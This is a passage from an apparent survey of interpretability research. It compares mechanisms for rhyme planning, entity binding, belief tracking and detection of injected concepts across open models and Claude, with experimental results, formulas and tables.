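Other groups soon built versions of the method for open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, described this work on the website Neuronpedia. The models included Google's Gemma-2-2B, a Llama model with a billion parameters and Qwen3-4B. Like Claude, Gemma answered the question about Dallas using both features for Texas and the shortcut. The group also found features related to the sound or spelling of rhymes. To rhyme with "bent", models appeared to use features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" or "-es", along with a few for "-ent" itself. But the group acknowledged that the behaviors and mechanisms in such small models were often less "exciting" than in Claude.

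Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet. They counted a feature as evidence of planning if it passed two tests:

- It points toward a token that the model has not yet written and that appears later in its output.
- Suppressing it at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token after that, and the later token disappears from the output.

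Gemma continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but it apparently didn't plan the rhyme as Claude had. None of its features passed both tests, and its features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. There, features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", to produce the rhyme.

On programming tasks, however, Gemma sometimes planned. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 tasks that it could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the rest. In one task, Gemma had to sort pairs of values by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before Gemma wrote a comma, features for the "1" that would appear several tokens later were already active. When the team suppressed these features, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never specified how to sort. The base version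 of the model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often planned too, but sometimes for the wrong token.

One couplet is little evidence about how Gemma writes poetry in general. The tests also look for a particular word, so a model that had planned a rhyme sound but not yet a word would count as improvising. The team's sparse autoencoders covered only the MLPs and were trained on the base model, so they may have missed features of the instruction-tuned model.

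### Planning in Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where "a" was right, but the two smallest also wrote "a" where "an" was right. The 4B and 8B models did better, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

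The smaller models sometimes failed even when they knew the next word. On a similar task about how many dogs are left, models below 14B parameters could work out that the answer was one and still write "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied them by five where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. The 4B and 8B models therefore had a rudimentary form of the mechanism, but far fewer of the features were active when these models failed.

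Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features for "accountant" again while freezing all the other features. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features. This counts against the alternative explanation that the direction for "accountant" resembles the direction for "an", which would require no planning.

Given the first lines of 985 couplets, the 14B model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme, and about 80% when a matching vowel counted. But its circuit differs from Claude's. Qwen begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry make the model attend back to the last word of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

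Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for another sound. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines ended in the new rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning. Backward planning would also require the model to choose earlier words that lead to the new rhyme. To test this, they removed the last word from each new line and from the original line, then had the model complete both while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the earlier words in the new line did not lead to it any better than those in the original.

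The larger models showed a few exceptions. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for "night" became active just before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models use these features to plan a short phrase, and that larger models may do this more reliably.

### A conflicting result from 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and report planning in all of them. Instead of transcoders, they used the difference between average activations. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they calculated

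$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}),$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the average activation at the end of first lines with that rhyme. They added $s$ at a single token, at the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. Only the models that rhymed worst did substantially less well.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to complete the line without the first one. If the line's earlier words lead toward the rhyme, the model should produce a rhyming word more often than chance, even though the prompt no longer shows that the line belongs to a couplet. All 23 models did so, and the rate was about the same for lines the team had steered toward a new rhyme as for ordinary lines.

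Part of this result may be due to topic. A first line that ends in "light" or "night" is often about the sky, and a second line on the same topic would tend to end in one of those words even if the model had planned nothing. Steering could also shift the topic, since the average activation for lines that rhyme with "light" presumably reflects more than sound. A better test would use pairs of first lines with the same topic and different rhymes. But Hanna and Ameisen may also have underestimated backward planning. Their rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them, and steering during the final test may have made up for any preparation the original line lacked.

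The two studies' findings are more consistent on the mechanism. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four examples, these heads alone accounted for 59 to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's choice of words. But they usually affected that choice only toward the end of the line, where the model wrote "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". This resembles the late lookup in Qwen3. Both studies are therefore evidence that open models look up the rhyme sound and sometimes prepare for it over the last few words. There is much weaker evidence that they arrange a whole line around a chosen word, as Claude did with "rabbit".

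These results may also explain why Nanda failed to replicate planned rhymes in Qwen 3.6 27B. If that model plans a sound rather than a word, the J-lens would miss the plan because it finds only single-token concepts.

### Competence and size

Planning does increase with size within a family, but models don't become able to plan at any single size. Qwen3 14B plans ahead for "an" but rarely for a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen attribute such differences to how common a task is in training, how much it matters for predicting text, how complex it is, and the model's capacity. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly, while couplets are rare. Post-training matters too, since Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than base models of the same size. Steering at the newline, the token that mattered in Claude, had a pronounced effect only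 in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and not in Qwen3 32B, the largest model they tested.

A model's abilities are therefore a better guide than its parameter count to whether it can stand in for a larger one. They depend on training data and post-training as well as size, and researchers can measure them directly, even in a closed model. The test should isolate the ability being studied, as Colors does for choosing labels. Researchers could reasonably use a model that does well on Colors but badly on MMLU to study how models choose a letter, but it would be a poor choice for studying how they work out which answer is correct. Maar and colleagues also found that models that rhymed better scored higher on the study's measures of planning, so a search for planned rhymes should start with models that rhyme well.

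Even when two models can both do a task, they may use different mechanisms, so finding that one of them lacks a mechanism shows only that the task can be done without it. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet as correctly as Claude did, but anyone who had studied only Gemma would have wrongly predicted that Claude improvises its rhymes.

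## Keeping track of objects and beliefs

Psychologists use stories like the one about Anna's keys to test whether people understand that someone else can be mistaken. To answer correctly, a model has to keep track of where the keys are and where Anna believes they are. Researchers have looked for the mechanisms behind both abilities in open models with up to 405 billion parameters, so the size gap to frontier models is smaller than in most of the earlier cases. It is less clear whether the mechanisms remain after post-training and still work in longer stories.

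### The binding problem

To complete the prompt "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the", a model must represent which object is in which box, as well as the objects and boxes themselves. Researchers call this the binding problem. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model has to represent them in its activations rather than retrieve them from its weights.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models label each pair with a binding ID. In the example, the representations of "apple" and "F" would both carry the label for pair 1, and those of "computer" and "Q" would carry the label for pair 2. When asked about Box F, the model would find the object with the matching label.

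Their main task told the model, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They hypothesized that the model represents country $a$ in pair $k$ as a sum,

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f_A(a)$ stands for the country and $b_A(k)$ is the label. People have labels of their own that work the same way. If this is right, adding $b_A(2) - b_A(1)$ to France and subtracting it from Thailand should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. In LLaMA-30B, this swap reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect, and swapping both kinds at once restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length did almost nothing.

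The labels also transferred between tasks. With three people, labels taken from a task about favorite fruits gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for labels from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, but not in the smaller ones, and their interventions worked better as models grew. Their more detailed experiments used LLaMA models with 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. They speculate that large models converge on the same core representations, so studying one would give insight into others of similar size. Two families of transformers are a narrow basis for that conjecture. Even if it is true, it only supports extrapolating from one large model to another, and the smallest Pythia models would be a poor guide to binding.

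The mechanism was not universal either. In a multiple-choice task that listed the options before the question, the model combined each letter directly with its option, without a separate label. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this task, so the experiment used Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model. The exception could therefore be due to the task or the model.

### One circuit before and after fine-tuning

To find out what further training does to such a mechanism, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. The prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. In Llama-7B, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups:

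1. Structure reader heads act where the queried box first appears in the text, and collect information about that part of the list.
2. Position detector heads act at the box's label in the question and determine the object's place in the list.
3. Position transmitter heads bring this information to the last token.
4. Value fetcher heads use it to attend to the right object and copy it.

This seems to contradict Feng and Steinhardt, who found that making names or countries appear to trade places in the text barely changed the answers. But both results can be right if the labels themselves encode a place in the list, such as "third", because Feng and Steinhardt changed only the words' apparent positions, not their labels.

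The team then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Random sets of 72 attention heads scored about zero. Surprisingly, training on arithmetic made the models much better at tracking boxes.

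To locate the improvement, the team introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama-7B and Goat-7B the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in Goat-7B. Replacing the value fetcher heads was enough to raise Llama-7B to Goat-7B's accuracy, and replacing the position transmitter heads also helped considerably. The method works only if both models encode information in compatible ways, which is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for two models trained separately.

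Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. Fine-tuning also enlarged the circuit. When they searched from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72, and the additional heads did the same jobs. The original circuit alone accounts for only 7 of the 16 percentage points that Goat-7B gained. Someone who had studied only Llama-7B would have described the algorithm correctly but missed many of the heads that carry it out.

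### Reinforcement learning

These fine-tunes are a weak proxy for the post-training of current frontier models. They trained a model to imitate conversations or worked arithmetic problems, and Llama-7B could already answer two-thirds of the box questions before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching correct answers through long chains of its own text, which could favor procedures that nobody demonstrated. Experiments on detecting injected concepts suggest that preference optimization may also create new abilities.

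Little direct evidence shows whether reinforcement learning reuses or replaces the base model's mechanisms. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) points out that earlier studies examined either the internals of finished models or the behavior of models trained with reinforcement learning, but not how the training changes the internals. It used reinforcement learning to teach Tic-Tac-Toe to instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and examined them with sparse autoencoders at each checkpoint. The models improved far more than with supervised fine-tuning, but the improvement came from better use of features of the prompt, and the analysis found no sign that they developed strategic reasoning.

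That result fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of what the model already has. But these models are very small and may be unable to learn strategies that a larger model would learn from the same rewards. A sparse autoencoder can also miss features. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that reinforcement learning may not use a model's full depth effectively, but this doesn't identify which mechanisms reinforcement learning changes.

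Cross-model patching would be a more informative test. DeepSeek has released both the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained from this base by reinforcement learning alone. Researchers could find the base model's circuit for tracking objects, then replace the outputs of its attention heads with those of the same heads in R1-Zero. If the base model then tracked objects better, reinforcement learning would have strengthened the existing circuit. If the replacement made no difference but R1-Zero still outperformed the base model, R1-Zero's advantage would have to come from somewhere else.

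### When the list gets longer

Prakash and colleagues used seven boxes, and Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended such lists to 20 groups of items and found that the positional mechanism was no longer enough.

They separated it from two alternatives with pairs of prompts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
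- Second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it into the original. Each mechanism then predicts a different response:

| Mechanism | What the inserted activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
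| Lexical | The pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, even though the mechanism looks redundant. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so it can't store "tea" at "Tim" for later lookup and has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" from "tea" instead. To check that this pointer differs from the answer itself, the team patched from second prompts whose answer, such as "cod", was missing from the original prompt. The model did not output "cod" after this patch, but it did when they patched one layer later, after it had retrieved the answer.

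With 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from neighboring groups. The other two mechanisms took over there, the lexical one mainly when the answer came last in its group and the reflexive one when it came first. The positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20.

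Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and each of the other terms raises the score of a single group. On a measure of similarity to Gemma-2-2B's output, where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95. An account in which the model uses only the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

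That comparison is slightly unfair to the older account. Position alone scores about 0.76 if the formula allows it to be blurry, so much of the improvement comes from the blur and not from the two new mechanisms. The 0.95 is for probabilities averaged over 150 patched prompts at a time, on one task, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

The overall pattern was the same in all nine models tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two of them did all ten. The pattern replicated broadly across models, but a mechanistic finding can also fail on different inputs to the same model. Conclusions drawn from Gemma-2-2B with three pairs would have been wrong for the same model with twenty, much as researchers who relied on the original IOI circuit were wrong about prompts with a second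 "Mary".

The list length at which position stops being enough may also depend on model size, since the positional mechanism was stronger in larger Qwen models. A frontier model might manage longer lists by position alone, but it also has to handle documents that mention hundreds of people and things. Ordinary text between the items also makes the task harder. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma-2-2B lost almost all positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

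If a model represents position imprecisely in the middle of a list, its wrong answers there should tend to be neighbors of the right one. Outsiders can test this on a closed model, provided the list is long enough for the model to make mistakes.

### Looking back to find a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, turned from objects to beliefs. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains, or answer "unknown" if he has no belief about the container in question. The team's account of how models find "beer" has five steps:

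1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind.
2. At "beer", it stores copies of the IDs of Bob and the bottle, next to the ID of the beer itself.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their IDs to the last token.
4. Attention matches these copies with the ones at "beer" and brings back the drink's ID, "first drink".
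5. The model uses that ID to look back once more, and retrieves the word "beer".

The team calls steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In each, the model places one copy of a piece of information where the content is and another where it will use the content. Attention later connects the two copies.

In one experiment on Llama-3-70B, the correct answer to the original prompt was "coffee", the second drink in its story. The correct answer to another prompt was "tea", the first drink in that story. Researchers took the activation at the last token of the other prompt and inserted it while the model processed the original prompt. In layers 34 to 52, this made the model answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and wrong for both prompts. The activation therefore represented "first drink" rather than the word "tea". After layer 56, the same patch made the model answer "tea", so the model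 had looked up the word by then.

The team also tested a version of the story in which Bob can observe Carla and so should know about the coffee. Patching the sentence about observation changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, the team had to patch both, as one would expect if the model was matching two copies of a label and a single patch changed only one of them. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this third lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the ordering ID of the observed character.

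### Which models could do it

The team chose models that scored above 80% both with and without statements about who could observe whom. The complete set of experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results when the team patched whole activations, but the team didn't search them for the smaller subspaces that carry each ID. Here are some of the accuracies:

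| Model | No observation | Observation stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 53% | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Instruction tuning made more difference here than doubling the size of Qwen. It may have given the models a new way to track beliefs, or it may only have made them better at following the prompt. The prompt contained six rules, including when to answer "unknown". Cross-model patching between the two versions of Qwen2.5-14B could help distinguish these explanations.

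### How much theory of mind this shows

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. The lookback experiments are strong evidence that three large open models use a systematic procedure to answer theory-of-mind questions about characters' beliefs. The models are unlikely to have memorized the stories, which were generated from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. Memorized associations also would not explain why a patch produces the one drink that is wrong for both prompts.

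The procedure could still be just binding with three items instead of two. "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and a model could answer "unknown" whenever it finds no matching combination. The prompt even includes the rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing. The stories also contain no false beliefs like Anna's about her keys, because Bob either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it.

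The team found preliminary evidence of the same lookbacks in Llama-3-70B on BigToM, a benchmark that does include false beliefs, but the IDs occupied different subspaces of the activations there. The model apparently used the same algorithm with different representations, which is weak universality within a single model. A monitoring tool that reads beliefs from one subspace might therefore miss them in another kind of story.

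In a stricter test, Carla would replace the beer in Bob's bottle with water while he is away. Researchers could then try to change the model's answer about what Bob believes without changing its answer about what the bottle contains. Success would make it much harder to argue that the model only tracks who did what.

With three characters in the story, all three models could still answer correctly when nobody observed anyone else, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same lookbacks. But none of the models, including the one with 405 billion parameters, could consistently answer correctly when the story stated who observed whom. Ordering IDs may also become unreliable with many characters, as positions did in the experiments with long lists, although nobody has tested this in stories about beliefs.

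We can reasonably expect a closed model that does well on two-character stories to use some kind of lookback, since the mechanism appeared in models from both Meta and Alibaba. There is much less reason to expect this for stories with many characters, or with beliefs that the reader has to infer from someone leaving the room, because there is no working mechanism in the open models to extrapolate from. A frontier model might also write down who knows what before it answers, then look up beliefs in its own notes. The lookback experiments didn't examine this route because they measured only the model's immediate answer.

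## Detecting an injected concept, in Claude and in open models

A model that could report its own internal states would be easier to supervise, but such reports are hard to check. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce similar descriptions without examining their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by putting a known state into the model and asking about it. Working at Anthropic, he found that closed Claude models sometimes detect the change, but he didn't identify the mechanism. Other researchers later traced one in the open model Gemma 3 27B, which raises the question of what that finding tells us about Claude.

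### Injecting a concept

Suppose the concept is bread. Concept injection then works like this:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activation $a_c$ at one layer, just before the reply.
2. She subtracts the average activation $\bar{a}$ for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is the concept's vector, $v_c = a_c - \bar{a}$.
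3. In a new conversation, she tells the model that she can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
4. She asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, she adds the vector to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_c.$$

Naming an injected concept is less impressive than detecting it, because injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to output "bread" anyway. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) illustrates this with Mamba-3 and Nemotron. The evaluator wrote the beginning of the reply, including the claim to detect an injected thought, and the model only had to supply the word. The injected word was Mamba-3's top prediction in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron's in 93 of 99. The paper acknowledges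 that this doesn't show that either model would have detected the injection on its own.

The model's "yes" is harder to explain, since the concept of bread has no obvious connection to the concept of an injected thought. Lindsey therefore treats the answer as indirect evidence that the model represents something about its own state, for example that it is unusual. He concedes that he did not find this representation.

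### Claude's reports

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never claimed to detect one.

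Claude usually noticed nothing when the injection was weak. When it was too strong, Claude became absorbed in the concept or produced garbled text. Some responses were mixed. For example, with the vector for "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the successes. Injection might make Claude more likely to say yes to any question, so he injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no. It did not say yes more often. Claude might also claim to detect an injection as a pretext for talking about the injected concept, such as bread. So he invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

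Lindsey cautions that the ability is unreliable, that the situation is unlike anything in training or normal use, and that the mechanism could be shallow and specialized. When Claude adds that a thought feels intense or out of place, it may be making this up. He also found that post-training matters, because the pretrained base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none did better than chance overall.

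### The same question in open models

In Lindsey's experiment, the injection continues while the model answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Latent Introspection*. They injected the concept only while the model processed a first exchange, whose text was fixed in advance, and removed the vector before asking about the injection. The model could then detect it only from the keys and values stored for those earlier tokens.

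At first, this made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The team then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose only to 0.8%.

The same document had very different effects in two larger models. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%:

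| Model | Accuracy without a document | Accuracy with the explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

An accuracy of 37.9% means Llama became about 24 percentage points less likely to say "yes" when there had been an injection. The explanation itself may not be what helped the larger Qwen model either, since its accuracy was between 79% and 94% with every document, including a cheerful one about gardening.

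The wording of the question mattered too. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the 32B model that they had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept, it reached 84% with the explanatory document, higher than with the true description. They infer that the model can't tell what kind of intervention took place. It also reached 84% when they asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and put meaningless text in place of the document.

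The model's written answers understate what it represents. The team used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to activations in intermediate layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, followed Lindsey's procedure more closely, testing 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect 4 to 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B claimed to detect 4 to 32%. Neither claimed to detect one in the control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. These rates are not directly comparable with Claude's 20%, because they leave out incoherent replies, which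 were common at high injection strengths and which Lindsey counted as failures.

### A different task for small models

The yes-or-no question does not work as a test of detection in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the question about an injected thought with its answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection shifted both sets of answers toward "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. Lindsey had found no such general shift in Claude. The question therefore measures something different in Llama-3.1-8B than in Claude.

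The team therefore gave six models, with 1 to 26 billion parameters, two tasks in which a general push toward answering "yes" would not help. In one, they injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. In the other, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. With five sentences to choose from, the 1B Llama model did no better than chance (20%), the 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B model about 88%.

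Those are the results at each model's best layer and strength. With ten sentences, where chance is 10%, the 3B model averaged 14.4% and the 8B model 16.8% across all the layers and strengths tested. Training the 1B model on examples of the task raised its average from 9.6% to 60.6%, so its size had not been the obstacle.

Hahami and colleagues call this introspection, but their task is easier than Lindsey's in one important respect. The prompt states that one sentence has an injected thought, so the model can compare that sentence with undisturbed ones and doesn't have to notice by itself that something is wrong. Good results are therefore weak evidence that small models share the ability Lindsey reported in Claude.

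### Evidence carriers and gates in Gemma 3 27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, investigated how open models detect injected concepts. They mostly used Gemma 3 27B and injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of its 62 layers. Gemma detected about 39% of the injections and had no false positives.

The signal that lets Gemma detect a concept does not lie along a single direction that favors "yes", though that would be the simplest explanation. The team divided the concepts into those Gemma often detected and those it rarely did, and took the direction from one group's average to the other's. They then gave often-detected concepts the values of rarely detected ones along this direction. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, but if only this direction mattered, it should have fallen to the second group's level, 8.8%. Swapping everything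 except this direction reduced detection about as much, to 44.4%.

To locate the mechanism, the team replaced the output of each later MLP with its average without an injection. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most, and replacing its output lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Doing the same to attention layers had little effect. They then used transcoders to break the MLPs into features, and arrived at this account:

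1. The injection activates "evidence carrier" features, mostly in the layers right after it. Each responds to a change in a particular direction, and responds more as the change gets stronger. Some are related to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections or to transitions in informal text.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61.
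3. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote the answer "No". When the evidence carriers suppress them, the model can say that it detects something.

The gates respond in an unusual way. Their activity is highest without an injection and falls whether the researcher adds a vector or subtracts it, so a graph of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V. A feature that reads a single direction cannot behave like this, because it would rise on one side and fall on the other. But it can if several features feed into it. In simplified form, for evidence carriers $e_i$ with preferred directions $d_i$,

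$$e_i = \max(0,\ \alpha\, d_i \cdot v_c), \qquad g = \max\Big(0,\ b - \sum_i w_i e_i\Big),$$

where $b$ is the gate's activity without an injection and the weights $w_i$ are positive. Suppose $b$ is 10 and there are two carriers with opposite directions, each with a weight of 2. An injection that raises either carrier to 4 lowers the gate from 10 to 2, so the gate falls in both cases.

Interventions support the account. When Macar and colleagues injected a concept but reset the top gates to their values without an injection, detection dropped from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they did the reverse, giving the gates their suppressed values in trials without an injection, Gemma falsely claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

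The first stage is less well established than the second. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones barely affected how often Gemma detected an injection. This makes the mechanism hard to call a circuit in the sense of a small set of components. The main gate's activity also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with whether Gemma detected the concept, so much of the difference in detection between concepts must have other causes.

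Two later papers describe attention heads instead. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a small circuit of heads that recurs in three model families. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to introspect. It finds heads that attend to the relevant token when an injection is positive or negative, and compares them to the gates in Gemma. The heads and the gates could belong to the same mechanism, which researchers may describe differently, as with addition, because they examine different parts of it.

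### How preference optimization produced detection

Macar and colleagues also studied when in training the ability appears, using published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B from after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. At each stage, they subtracted the false positive rate from the detection rate. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was −11.5 percentage points, so the model claimed an injection less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After preference optimization, it was +9.8 points.

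The method used was direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts, and $\sigma$ again maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning only makes good responses more likely, while DPO makes them more likely relative to bad ones.

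To find out which part of the method was responsible, the team trained OLMo themselves on 5,000 such pairs:

| Training | Detections minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
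| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The effect evidently comes from comparing good and bad responses. It doesn't depend on the subject matter, because it persisted when any one domain was left out of the training data. But the official DPO checkpoint both detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of trials, up from 1.7% before DPO, so the model mostly learned to notice an injection rather than to identify the concept.

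Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than just revealing an existing one. In Gemma's base model, the upside-down V was much weaker. This differs from the box experiments, where fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that Llama-7B already had. However, Gemma's base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so it had no firm default of "No" for an injection to suppress. Preference optimization may have added that default to a model that was already sensitive to unusual activations.

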